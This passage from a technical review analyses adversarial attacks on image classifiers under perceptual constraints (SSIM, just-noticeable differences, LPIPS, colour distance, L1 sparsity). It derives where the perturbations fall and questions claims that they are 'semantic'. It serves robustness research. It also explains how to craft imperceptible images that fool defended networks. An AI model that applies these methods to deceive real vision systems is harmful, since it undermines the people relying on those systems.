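$$b = \eta a + R\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b - a = (\eta-1)\,a + R\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

With this closed form, each step needs only one gradient and a little arithmetic, so the method takes about as much computation as projected gradient descent. Pochimireddy and colleagues compare the step with that of a plain L2 attack, which moves a fixed distance along the gradient. The two steps are nearly the same, except that the SSIM step leaves out the average of the gradient, because $S_1$ handles brightness separately, and slightly increases contrast.

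For the photograph with a standard deviation of 50, requiring $S_2 \ge 0.98$ allows a typical change of about 10 grey levels per pixel along the gradient. The contrast term, which strengthens the picture's existing contrast both on and off the object, contributes only about 1 level.

When SSIM is computed over a single window, it affects how large the perturbation can be in each picture but has almost no influence on where the changes fall. A photograph with half the contrast would get a step of about 5 levels instead of 10, in the same pattern of pixels as a plain L2 attack. If a plain L2 attack misses the bird, this one will too. A single-window constraint therefore cannot explain why the changes would fall on important regions.

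### Many small windows

SSIM normally uses small windows, and this makes a real difference. The formula for $1-S_2$ still holds in each window. If the change is small enough to leave the local variance $\sigma^2$ roughly as it was, dividing the top and bottom by the number of pixels in the window gives

$$\text{local SSIM} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2 + C_2},$$

where MSE is the mean squared change in that window. Trudeau and Martini (2026), in *Estimating SSIM from MSE for DCT-Based Compressed Images*, use this approximation to estimate the quality of compressed pictures without analysing each one window by window. The denominator gives the size of the discount that SSIM allows for changes in busy windows.

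An attack with a budget for the average SSIM loss has to raise the training loss as much as it can while keeping the total of these costs fixed. For pixel $k$ with gradient $g_k$ and local variance $\sigma_k^2$, the problem is

$$\max_\delta \sum_k g_k\delta_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \frac{\delta_k^2}{2\sigma_k^2 + C_2} \le B.$$

At the best solution, each pixel must give the same gain for a little more cost. Setting the derivative of the gain equal to a multiplier $\mu$ times the derivative of the cost gives $g_k = 2\mu\,\delta_k/(2\sigma_k^2 + C_2)$, and therefore

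$$\delta_k \;\propto\; g_k\,(2\sigma_k^2 + C_2).$$

The best perturbation is the gradient multiplied by twice the local variance plus a constant, $C_2$, which is 58.5 for grey levels from 0 to 255. A window with variance 2500, such as foliage in sharp focus, has a multiplier of 5058.5, while a nearly smooth window with variance 25 has a multiplier of 108.5. If the gradients are equal, the attack changes the foliage about 47 times as much as the smooth window.

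Suppose an image shows an egg lying in straw, and the classifier's loss is three times as sensitive to a pixel on the egg as to one in the straw. A plain L2 attack would change the egg pixel three times as much. If the egg has variance 25 and the straw 2500, the SSIM attack would instead change the straw pixel more than 15 times as much as the egg pixel. It would shift the perturbation from the egg to the straw, even though the loss is more sensitive to the egg.

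The ratio is smaller if each window has its own SSIM limit, because a busy window can't use up the allowance of a smooth one. Each separate window then has its own ball, and the typical change in it is proportional to $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + C_2}$, whatever the overall strength of the gradient there. At a limit of 0.98, the busy window can change by about 10 grey levels per pixel and the smooth one by 1.5, so the ratio is still nearly seven.

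These figures rely on several simplifications. Real windows overlap, so a pixel's penalty is an average over all the windows that contain it. A perturbation that brightens a whole window evenly is measured by $S_1$ instead, which penalizes it very little where the picture is already bright. The approximation is also less accurate when the perturbation is strong enough to change the local variance.

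Trudeau and Martini tested their estimates on 74 photographs at a range of JPEG qualities, and the estimation error stayed below 1% at typical settings. But JPEG spreads its errors much more evenly than the attack would. In their data, the squared error grew roughly in proportion to the local standard deviation, which would make it 10 times as large in the busy window as in the smooth one. The average-SSIM attack would make it more than 2,000 times as large. The formula is a good guide to which regions the attack would change most, but the exact ratio could be quite inaccurate at large budgets.

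Engineers have used the same term for the opposite purpose. *Perceptually inspired weighted MSE optimization using irregularity-aware graph Fourier transform* (Lu, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) derives compression weights from $2\sigma^2 + C_2$ so that smooth regions get the most accurate coding. On four test pictures with uniform quantisation, this reduced file sizes by 2.1% to 8.2% at equal quality on a multi-scale version of SSIM. At equal ordinary SSIM, the files were 1.3% to 3.8% larger, so designing a method around the SSIM formula doesn't necessarily improve the SSIM score. Methods for hiding messages in pictures follow a similar rule, giving changes in texture a low penalty.

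None of this requires a link between texture and meaning, but photographs often have one. Photographers focus on their subject, which leaves the background blurred and therefore low in variance. If a bird with sharp feathers were in front of an out-of-focus hedge, the perturbation would concentrate on the bird because of its feathers, but it might not if the hedge were also sharp. An SSIM constraint could therefore put changes on the object in many ImageNet photographs without being any better than a plain attack at finding what the classifier relies on.

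### The test on ImageNet

Pochimireddy and colleagues attacked MobileNetV2, a compact network trained on ImageNet. As the reference for which regions matter, they used saliency maps from Grad-CAM++, which draws them from a network's internal activations and gradients. They calculated precision, the share of perturbed pixels that lie in the salient region, and recall, the share of the salient region that the perturbation covers.

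The SSIM attack had a precision of 0.358 and a recall of 0.084, while attacks that use Lp norms had precisions of 0.133 to 0.198. It perturbed 4.5% of the pixels, compared with 30% to 98% for the others. The claim that perceptual guidance makes perturbations semantic is based on these figures, which at face value show a smaller perturbation with about twice the precision.

Some of that gap follows from how much of the picture each attack changes. One of the Lp attacks changed 98% of the pixels, so its precision of 0.161 must be close to the salient region's share of the picture. An attack that changed pixels at random would have about the same precision. The SSIM attack's figures imply a slightly larger salient region, about 19% of the picture, though averages over many pictures needn't agree exactly.

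The precision of 0.358 is about twice the 0.16 to 0.19 expected from random placement, but 64% of the perturbed pixels still lay outside the salient region. Recall is low partly because the attack perturbed only 4.5% of the picture. Even if every perturbed pixel had been salient, the attack could have covered only about a quarter of the salient region, and it covered a third of that maximum.

A more serious difficulty is that Pochimireddy and colleagues use the SSIM map, not the change in pixel values, to decide which pixels count as "perturbed". A change of 2 grey levels per pixel lowers the local SSIM score by about 0.037 in a window of variance 25, but by only 0.0008 in a window of variance 2500. A plain attack that spreads its changes evenly would therefore show up on the map mostly in smooth regions, such as sky or a blurred hedge, which the SSIM attack avoids. Part of the SSIM attack's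 advantage may come from scoring every attack with SSIM when only that attack tried to keep SSIM high.

This also means the 4.5% figure doesn't show that the other 95.5% of the pixels kept their original values. The gradient-times-variance rule gives no reason to expect that they did. Since $C_2$ is positive, the rule changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient, even in a perfectly flat window. The perturbation may well be semi-sparse, but an SSIM map can't establish that it is sparse.

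The attacks also had very different budgets. A larger perturbation damages more windows, so it covers more of the SSIM map and its precision moves towards chance. Pochimireddy and colleagues compared attacks at matched SSIM, but there they report how often each one fooled the network. The plain L2 attack succeeded on 97.6% of pictures at an SSIM of 0.998, so an attack with no perceptual term can meet a very strict SSIM limit and still nearly always work. At that SSIM, its map would have to be almost free of damage too, and the interesting comparison is between the small amounts of damage left in each attack's map.

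A fairer test would compare the precision of the same number of pixels from each perturbation, say the 4.5% that changed most in grey level. It would also need a control that selects pixels without a classifier. This could be the 4.5% of each photograph with the highest local variance, scored against the Grad-CAM++ map. If those pixels reached a precision of about 0.36, texture would be enough to explain the result. Photographs of smooth objects on busy backgrounds would separate the two explanations most clearly, because the changes should fall on the background if they follow local variance and on the object if they follow semantic content.

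The experiment supports only the conclusion that, on MobileNetV2, the damage SSIM measures falls in salient regions about twice as often as expected by chance. The constraint probably contributes to this through local contrast.

### What the constraint does to an attack's strength

Hameed and György instead wanted to know whether a search with an SSIM limit could fool networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. Such networks resist small Lp perturbations quite well. Larger perturbations still fool them, but may ruin the picture so badly that a wrong answer hardly counts as a mistake.

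The attack uses the same split into $S_1$ and $S_2$, with a lower limit on each. Two further constraints keep the search in the region where these limits define convex sets. The attack lowers the margin by gradient steps and adjusts a weight for each constraint, raising it while the image violates that constraint. The weight on similarity therefore doesn't have to be fixed in advance, but the method doesn't guarantee the best solution because the classifier is not convex.

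One version starts from the original picture. Another starts from the output of the elastic net attack and tries to reduce the distortion introduced by that attack, which penalises L1 and squared L2 distance together.

On handwritten digits, projected gradient descent fooled an adversarially trained network only 7% of the time at the perturbation budget used in training. The elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or nearly all the pictures. Every picture from the SSIM attacks had an SSIM score above 0.5, while some of the elastic net pictures were unrecognisable.

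The two altered 3s with nearly equal Lp distances come from this experiment. The elastic net attack produced the nearly unrecognisable one, which the network labelled 9. The SSIM attack that started from it produced the legible one, which the network labelled 8.

Hameed and György write the SSIM formula with means and variances over the whole picture, but the scores of these two pictures, 0.39 and 0.58, must come from small windows. If a 3 consists of 100 white pixels on a black 28 by 28 grid, a change with an L2 length of 2.7 would leave a whole-picture score of about 0.95. Small windows give much lower scores because most of the grid is blank. Adding faint speckle (standard deviation 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) reduces $S_2$ to about 0.08 in a blank window, but only to 0.98 in a window half filled by a white stroke.

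If the search also used small windows, the similarity constraint would have strongly favored cleaning up the background and confining changes to the strokes. That would explain why the repaired 3 is easier to read. It would also put the perturbation on the object, but in these images the object is also the high-variance region, so digits can't show which of the two attracts the changes.

The SSIM attack did not always beat the elastic net attack. When Hameed and György counted only successes with an SSIM of at least 0.8, all three attacks worked on more than 80% of the digits. Above that SSIM level, the elastic net attack did somewhat better than the SSIM attack that started from the original picture, and the repaired version did best. Optimising SSIM directly can evidently lead to a worse solution than beginning with an ordinary distance.

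For the small colour images in CIFAR-10, they used three networks with different kinds of adversarial training. They first ran projected gradient descent with budgets above the standard 8 grey levels. The table gives the networks' accuracy when the attack maximises the usual training loss.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Largest change 8/255 | Largest change 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
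| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant | 86.1% | 47.0% | 8.4% |
| Feature scattering, which perturbs pictures using their features | 90.0% | 70.8% | 61.6% |

The last column exaggerates the networks' weakness. When Hameed and György looked at the pictures with low SSIM scores, they found many that the attack had destroyed and some that now showed a different class. Pictures of an aeroplane and a deer, for example, had turned into a frog, a dog and a bird. A network that gives such a picture its new label is arguably correct.

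Projected gradient descent produces a series of altered images. Keeping the successful one with the highest SSIM, without changing the attack's steps, raised the success rate by 6–11% when SSIM had to be at least 0.8. Part of the apparent benefit of a perceptual constraint may therefore come just from stopping before the image deteriorates further.

The full SSIM attacks were stronger still. With no minimum SSIM score, they fooled all three networks on every one of 1,000 test pictures, while the elastic net attack did not always succeed on the networks with standard and "free" training. Against feature scattering, the hardest of the three for projected gradient descent, the SSIM attack succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than the elastic net attack at a minimum score of 0.8, and up to 20 points more often at 0.9. Of the SSIM attack's successes, 0.65% scored below 0.7, compared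 with 4.5% for the elastic net attack.

These results are good evidence that SSIM is a better budget than an Lp norm for testing such networks. They don't test the semantic claim, because Hameed and György didn't measure where the changes fell. *DASH* (2025), which combines existing attacks to make them harder to notice, also uses SSIM to limit the perturbation. It reports similar results with LPIPS, but two measures can give equally effective attacks and still put the changes in different places.

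People may also see the change even when the score is high. From inspecting their pictures, Hameed and György judged that a score of about 0.7 is enough to keep the class recognisable, but that even at 0.95 or above the modifications "are not truly imperceptible". Averaging over windows helps to explain this, because a picture can score 0.95 with 5% of its windows at zero and the rest untouched. For colour pictures, Hameed and György also average the score over the red, green and blue channels, so 0.85 in one channel and perfect scores in the other two give 0.95.

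## Placing changes where the eye is least sensitive

An SSIM constraint tends to send changes into busy texture as a side effect of its formula. Other researchers deliberately put the perturbation where perceptual models predict people are least likely to notice it. The object in the image is often a poor place for it, because people usually look there.

The same reasoning favours broad changes over sparse ones. Suppose each pixel $k$ has a threshold $J_k$, and nobody notices a change that stays within it. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss, the best small perturbation solves

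$$\max_\delta \sum_k g_k\delta_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_k| \le J_k,$$

and the solution is $\delta_k = J_k\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)$. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by its full threshold, because leaving it alone would waste a change that nobody could see. Suppose the gradients are all the same size and every threshold is 3 grey levels. An attack restricted to 1% of the pixels would have to change each of them by 300 grey levels to have the same effect, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

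This argument holds only if the thresholds still apply when every pixel changes at once. They may not, because many changes that are invisible alone could form a visible pattern together.

### Thresholds for a noticeable difference

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, take their thresholds from research on image compression, where engineers call them just-noticeable differences. The threshold combines a texture term $T_k$, which is large near edges and in busy areas, with a brightness term $A_k$:

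$$J_k = T_k + A_k - 0.3\min(T_k, A_k).$$

The last part allows for overlap between the two effects. The brightness term is 17 grey levels in black areas and falls to 0 at mid-grey. It then jumps to 3, which looks like a misprint, and rises to 6 in white areas. A smooth sky at grey level 200 has a threshold of about 4.7. In dark foliage at grey level 32, the brightness term is about 8.5, and adding a texture term of 20 would give a threshold of about 26 after allowing for overlap.

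The attack follows the sign of the gradient, as in the solution above, but multiplies the thresholds by 2.2 to 2.35 so that it succeeds often enough. Many of the changes may therefore be visible by the model's estimate.

Wang, Feng and colleagues needed large changes because they computed each perturbation on one network, Inception v3, and tested it on six others that the attack could not access. Thresholds brought modest gains. The strongest ordinary attack they tried, which allowed changes of up to 14 grey levels everywhere in the image, succeeded 49.5% of the time. With thresholds, the success rate was similar, at 50.3%, and FSIMc, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.816 to 0.851. When they compared three ordinary attacks with threshold versions at matched image quality, thresholds raised the success rate by 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

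Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the invisibility of adversarial examples with perceptually adaptive perturbation*, build the thresholds into the Lp norm itself. For L∞, one can write such a limit as

$$\max_k \frac{|\delta_k|}{J_k} \le \alpha.$$

A change of 6 grey levels where the threshold is 3 counts the same as a change of 20 where the threshold is 10, because each is twice the threshold. The method lowered the LPIPS distance by an average of 8% compared with other attacks designed to transfer between networks.

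### Separate weights for smooth areas, edges and texture

A weighted penalty can also steer changes away from smooth areas without setting a threshold for each pixel. Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, minimise

$$\|M \odot (x' - x)\|_2^2,$$

where $M$ is 1 in smooth areas, 0.5 in texture and 0.3 at edges. To sort the pixels, they apply a filter that responds to directional detail. A weak response marks a smooth area. Where the response is strong, the pixel counts as texture if many of its neighbours also respond strongly, and as an edge otherwise.

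For a small perturbation, the best change at each pixel is proportional to $g_k/M_k^2$. If the gradients are equal, an edge pixel changes about 11 times as much as a smooth one, and a texture pixel changes 4 times as much. In a photo of a bird, the edge pixels include the outlines of the branches behind it as well as the outline of the bird.

Quan and colleagues tested this in a setting where the attacker sees only the classifier's top label. The attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original over thousands of queries. After 12,000 queries to a ResNet-50 network, one version of the attack reached a median SSIM of 0.80 with the weighted penalty and 0.55 with plain L2. The weighted version scored better even though it changed the picture more, with about 1.6 times the squared error.

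*Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (2023) discounts changes in texture when deciding where to put noise. SSIM also discounts these changes, so it is a favourable test for the method. Quan and colleagues also ran a human study that favoured their method, but they add that its advantage shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller, since nobody notices very faint noise wherever it is.

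### Fine patterns instead of broad shapes

The eye is also less sensitive to some patterns than to others. The frequency version of the attack by Wang, Feng and colleagues uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform shade to a fine checkerboard. Each step of the attack changes the amounts of these patterns by

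$$\Delta X = \beta\, J_f \odot G,$$

where $J_f$ holds a visibility threshold for each pattern, $G$ is the gradient with respect to the amounts, and $\beta$ sets the step size.

Each of the 64 patterns is nonzero at every pixel, so changing the amount of just one alters the whole block, at least before rounding. A perturbation that changes only a few frequencies can therefore change most of the pixels.

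This version did much better than the spatial one. Its FSIMc score was 0.921 at a success rate of 50.5%, and ten volunteers also preferred its pictures. At matched quality, it succeeded 10.1 to 13.1 percentage points more often than the ordinary attacks. There was a trade-off that the average success rate doesn't show, although the paper's title calls the improvement free. Compared with the strongest ordinary attack, success fell from 67% to 55% on the three networks with standard training and rose from 32% to 46% on the three with adversarial training.

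Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, restrict the perturbation to high frequencies by penalising changes in a coarse version of the picture, $\phi(x)$:

$$D(x,x') = \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_1.$$

With the chosen wavelet, $\phi$ replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average. Raising all four pixels by 1 gives a penalty of 4. Raising two by 5 and lowering the other two by 5 gives no penalty because the average is unchanged, even though each pixel changes five times as much.

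They add this penalty to an attack that pushes the network's features away from those of the original image and towards those of a very different picture. Without the penalty, the changes fell mainly on the object and some smooth parts of the background, but adding it moved them to edges and complex textures. The success rate on ImageNet stayed almost the same (98.6% without the penalty, 98.0% with it), while the average L2 length of the changes fell from 2.34 to 1.81.

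Elliott and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their work, adding a perceptual term moved changes away from the body of the object. Luo and colleagues also rely on pictures to show where the changes fall, so we can't tell from either result how often each pattern occurs.

The penalty formula alone doesn't explain why the changes move to edges. Because $\phi$ is linear, the penalty depends only on the perturbation, not on the image beneath it. A fine checkerboard incurs no penalty in either dense leaves or an empty sky. The changes probably gather at edges because the classifier is more sensitive to fine patterns there. Their location therefore depends on both the classifier and the similarity measure, even when the measure was designed to hide changes.

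### Colour distance

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, use the fact that equal changes in red, green and blue values don't look equally large. They measure each pixel's change with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. The penalty adds up the differences over the image, and *DASH* writes it as

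$$\sum_k |\Delta E(x_k, x'_k)|.$$

Among other corrections, CIEDE2000 divides a difference in colour strength by $1 + 0.045C$, where $C$ is the average strength of the two colours. For a vivid red with $C = 80$, the divisor is 4.6, so the same difference counts less than a quarter as much as it would near grey. This correction would favour changes in vivid areas, whether that means a red bird in front of a grey wall or a red wall behind a grey bird.

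Zhao and colleagues compared their colour-based method with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and both always succeeded. With the longest search, their method's perturbations had a 37% larger L2 norm and a 76% larger maximum single change, but a 39% lower total colour distance. This supports their view that a perturbation can be imperceptible without having a small Lp norm, although the comparison uses the same colour distance that their method minimises.

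Colour distance compares each pixel only with its original value, so it does not reflect whether the surrounding area is smooth. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) adds a separate constraint that limits changes in smooth regions.

### Broad changes that resemble lighting

The best counterexample to a general link between perceptual constraints and sparsity comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*. They replace the L2 distance in Carlini and Wagner's attack with LPIPS:

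$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') + f(x').$$

The term $f$ falls to zero once the attack succeeds. The attack fooled all four networks every time, but its perturbations were much larger than those of the L2 version. They often looked like a change in lighting or contrast across the picture. With the same settings, the L2 version produced fine, multicoloured noise, so the distance measure probably explains the difference.

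LPIPS rescales the activations at each position to unit length, which helps explain this result. Suppose lower contrast reduces the activations of two channels at one position by 10%, from 3 and 4 to 2.7 and 3.6. Both pairs rescale to 0.6 and 0.8, so LPIPS measures no change. The penalty used by Elliott and colleagues doesn't rescale, so it measures a squared change of 0.25, which it multiplies by 10,000. Real changes in lighting don't reduce every activation equally, but LPIPS still discounts the shared part of the reduction. Two penalties on network features can therefore lead to very different perturbations.

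Wang, Wu and colleagues nevertheless call their perturbations semantic. They gave the classifiers only the perturbation and checked whether the label matched that of either the original or the adversarial picture. It matched 73% to 87% of the time, compared with 36% to 48% for the L2 version.

This shows that the perturbation contains recognisable content, but not that the changes are concentrated on the object. If an attack lowers the contrast of a photograph of a bird, the difference between the original and the altered picture is a faint negative of the whole photograph. A classifier might well recognise the bird in that negative, although the background is there too.

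The evidence for broad changes is again a small set of pictures, without measurements of size or sparsity. A few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that perceptual constraints always produce sparse perturbations, but they don't show how often LPIPS produces broad ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried SSIM in the same attack and found much of the noise along the four sides of the picture. This is probably because SSIM averages scores from a sliding window. If an 11 by 11 window must fit inside the picture, 121 windows cover a pixel in the middle but only one covers a corner pixel. Changes near the border therefore have little effect on the average score, whatever the picture shows there.

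### Small changes against well-placed ones

Placement matters most when the perturbation has to be large. *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to make the perturbation as small as possible, with an L∞ limit and no perceptual term. The attack uses the steps of a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, but it doesn't use a generator network. It adds fixed random noise to the photograph and removes it over 1,000 steps, adjusting the noise slightly at each step to lower the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The adjustments shrink as that probability falls.

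They compared it with earlier attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 photographs. The colour attack here is a second method by Zhao and colleagues.

| Attack | Success | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 98.6% | 8.17 | 0.883 | 0.0517 |
| Colour distance | 98.8% | 2.05 | 0.989 | 0.0029 |
| Low-frequency penalty | 99.7% | 2.65 | 0.991 | 0.0021 |
| AdvAD | 99.7% | 1.06 | 0.998 | 0.0005 |

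AdvAD scores best on both perceptual measures without optimising either. Li and colleagues describe its changes as uniform across the picture, while those of the colour and low-frequency attacks follow edges and texture. When the attacker has full access to an undefended network, making the changes smaller can evidently improve similarity more than placing them where the eye is less sensitive.

AdvAD also leaves at least half of the picture's values unchanged, although its changes are spread over the whole picture. The attack rounds its result to whole grey levels, so any value that changes must change by at least one level. The perturbation has an L2 length of 1.06, so at most about 73,000 of the picture's 150,528 values can have changed.

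AdvAD does less well against adversarially trained networks. *DASH* tests it on seven of them, along with its own method of combining ten existing attacks. At each of three stages, DASH takes a weighted average of the pictures these attacks produce and passes it to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimising

$$1.3\, f_y(x') + \big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big),$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The table shows the results for one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. The average success rate covers the network alone and with four methods that clean the picture before classification. FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of pictures, and lower is better.

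| Attack | Success, network alone | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 | 32.5 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 | 45.7 |
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 | 41.1 |

DASH clearly beats AdvAD here. Its abstract reports improvements of 20.63 percentage points in success rate and about 5.7 in FID, but the two figures come from different networks. On the network in the table, the FID improvement is 4.6.

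DASH's results are much closer to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no perceptual term. DASH's main advantage over that attack is that its perturbations survive cleaning. On ImageNet, DASH had an average success rate of 97.0% with an SSIM of 0.965, compared with 85.0% and 0.978 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 87.9% and 0.713 for AdvAD.

Training with SSIM has little effect on where DASH puts its changes. It influences only 33 weights, one for each of ten attacks and a "do nothing" option at each of three stages, and DASH applies the same weights to every picture. A weighted average of attacks that change most of the picture will usually change most of it too. Training with LPIPS instead of SSIM even gave a slightly worse LPIPS distance (0.0155 versus 0.0139).

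### How the measures compare

Most of the locations in this table come from the formulas or from published pictures, because few of the papers measured how much of the change fell on the object.

| Measure | What it makes cheap | Where the change goes | Sparse or concentrated on the object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own features | Patterns that the penalised layers amplify little | Often the object, in VGG networks | Often concentrated; at most semi-sparse |
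| SSIM in small windows | Changes in high-contrast areas | Texture, on or off the object | Concentrated if the object has the most texture; not shown to be sparse |
| Just-noticeable differences | Changes in dark or textured areas | Most of the picture, especially texture | Neither |
| Perceptual feature fidelity | Changes at edges, then in texture | Edges and texture throughout the picture | Neither |
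| Low-frequency penalty | Fine patterns that leave local averages unchanged | Edges and texture, including object outlines | Neither in general |
| Colour distance | Colour changes that people barely see | Depends on the colours and the classifier | Neither in general |
| LPIPS, as in Demiguise | Changes in lighting and contrast | Broad areas | Neither |
| SSIM, as in DASH | Mixtures of existing attacks with a high average score | Wherever those attacks put it | Probably neither |
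| L∞ limit, as in AdvAD | Very small changes to any pixel | Evenly across the picture | Partly sparse after rounding; not concentrated |

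## What makes a perturbation sparse

Rounding makes AdvAD's perturbations partly sparse without any perceptual measure. Penalizing the number of changes, applying a mask, or reducing the size of the perturbation can also make it sparse. Researchers have to rule out these causes before they can attribute sparsity to a perceptual constraint.

### Why smooth penalties don't produce exact zeros

Suppose that changing a pixel by $\delta$ raises an attack's objective by $g\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient, and adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\delta^2$. The gain minus the penalty is largest when the marginal penalty, $\delta$, equals the marginal gain, $g$, so two pixels with gradients of 0.9 and 0.2 change by 0.9 and 0.2. Doubling the penalty halves both changes, but no finite penalty of this kind reduces either to zero, because a small enough change always raises the objective by more than the penalty.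 Changing the second pixel by 0.01, for example, raises the objective by 0.002 and adds a penalty of 0.00005.

An L1 penalty, $\beta|\delta|$, costs the same for every unit of change, including the first. If $\beta$ is 0.3, changing the second pixel would gain 0.2 per unit and cost at least 0.3, so the attack leaves it alone. The first pixel stops at 0.6, where the two penalties together cost 0.9 per unit. The general rule, known as soft thresholding, is

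$$\delta = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\max(|g| - \beta,\, 0).$$

| Penalty | Change where the gradient is 0.9 | Change where it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic, doubled | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic plus L1 with weight 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Most perceptual measures behave like the quadratic penalty. Squared feature distance, LPIPS and the loss in SSIM are zero for the original picture and grow roughly with the square of a small change. A pixel with any influence on the margin will therefore almost always change a little. The perturbation can still be semi-sparse, as Elliott and colleagues describe theirs, because a perceptual term can penalize changes to some pixels much more than changes to others.

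Luo and colleagues' low-frequency penalty applies absolute values only to block averages, so it can leave those averages exactly unchanged while every pixel changes.

### Adding an L1 penalty

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced the elastic-net attack that Hameed and György later used for comparison. It minimises

$$c\,f(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ falls as the classifier moves towards a chosen wrong label. With $\beta = 0$ this is Carlini and Wagner's objective. After each gradient step, the attack resets every value that lies within $\beta$ of the original and moves every other value back towards the original by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and the original value is 0.5, a proposed value of 0.5008 returns to 0.5 and a proposed value of 0.51 becomes 0.509.

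The standard version of this method multiplies $\beta$ by the step size before thresholding. Chen and colleagues skip this multiplication, so with their initial step of 0.01, a $\beta$ of 0.001 acts like an L1 weight of 0.1, which is 100 times the weight written in the objective.

All three versions of the attack in the table always succeeded against Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs. The last column is $(L_1/L_2)^2$, the number of values that would have changed if all the changes were equally large. For a single picture, at least this many values changed, but the figures here are approximate because they come from average norms.

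| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Equivalent number of changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 | 108,000 |
| Elastic net, result with the lowest combined penalty | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 | 2,000 |
| Elastic net, result with the lowest L1 | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 | 650 |

Inception v3 normally takes 268,203 values per picture, so the equivalent number falls from about 40% of them to less than 1%. The L2 length more than doubles, so the perturbation didn't become sparser by shrinking. On colour thumbnails, Chen and colleagues also ran their own algorithm with the L1 term switched off ($\beta = 0$). Raising $\beta$ to 0.01 reduced the equivalent number from about 1,170 to 120 out of 3,072, with a success rate of at least 99.9% at both settings.

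An L1 penalty makes a perturbation sparse only if the search can set pixel changes to exactly zero. When Chen and colleagues added the penalty to Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method, the average L1 distance on handwritten digits fell only from 22.46 to 22.27. With a thresholding step that sets small changes to zero, the same penalty reduced it from 22.63 to 13.56.

The choice of budget matters too. If an attack has an Lp budget with $p$ above 1, and one ignores the valid range of pixel values, the best small step is

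$$\delta_k \;\propto\; \mathrm{sign}(g_k)\,|g_k|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

For gradients of 0.9 and 0.2, the change at the larger gradient is 4.5 times the change at the smaller one when $p$ is 2, and about 150 times when $p$ is 1.3. As $p$ approaches 1, the smaller change quickly becomes negligible, though it never reaches zero.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine network architectures and four datasets. They set each perturbation budget so that the attack cut the network's accuracy to a third, which makes the comparison fairer than arbitrary budgets would. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which rescales $L_1/L_2$ to range from 0 (all changes are equal) to 1 (only one value changes).

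Both measures peaked near $p = 1.3$, although people usually associate sparsity with $p = 1$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the optimiser, because they had to use a different one at exactly $p = 1$. For most networks, that optimiser changed more pixels than the other did at $p = 1.01$. Its perturbations still looked more concentrated on the object, at least in networks without adversarial training. Neither optimiser used a perceptual term, so changing the algorithm alone can reduce sparsity while increasing concentration.

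### Attacks that limit the number of pixels

Finding the smallest set of pixels that changes a label is computationally infeasible in general. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) approximates the solution by treating the boundary between two labels as flat near the image. It changes the most influential colour value as far as necessary, moving to the next most influential one if that value reaches its limit. If the real boundary turns out to be curved, it repeats the procedure.

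For example, suppose the margin has to fall by 1, and two values lower it by 0.9 and 0.2 per unit of change. Without limits, the attack would change only the first, by 1.11. If neither can change by more than 1, the first changes by 1 and the second by 0.5 to make up the rest. Limiting individual changes therefore makes the perturbation less sparse.

The valid range of pixel values limits how much each pixel can change. An L1 attack that ignored this limit fooled a VGG-16 network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping the results to the valid range cut its success rate to 13%. SparseFool, a more complex attack, respects the range from the start. It fooled four ImageNet networks every time, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, depending on the network. Random changes to a similar number of values succeeded only 10% to 18% of the time.

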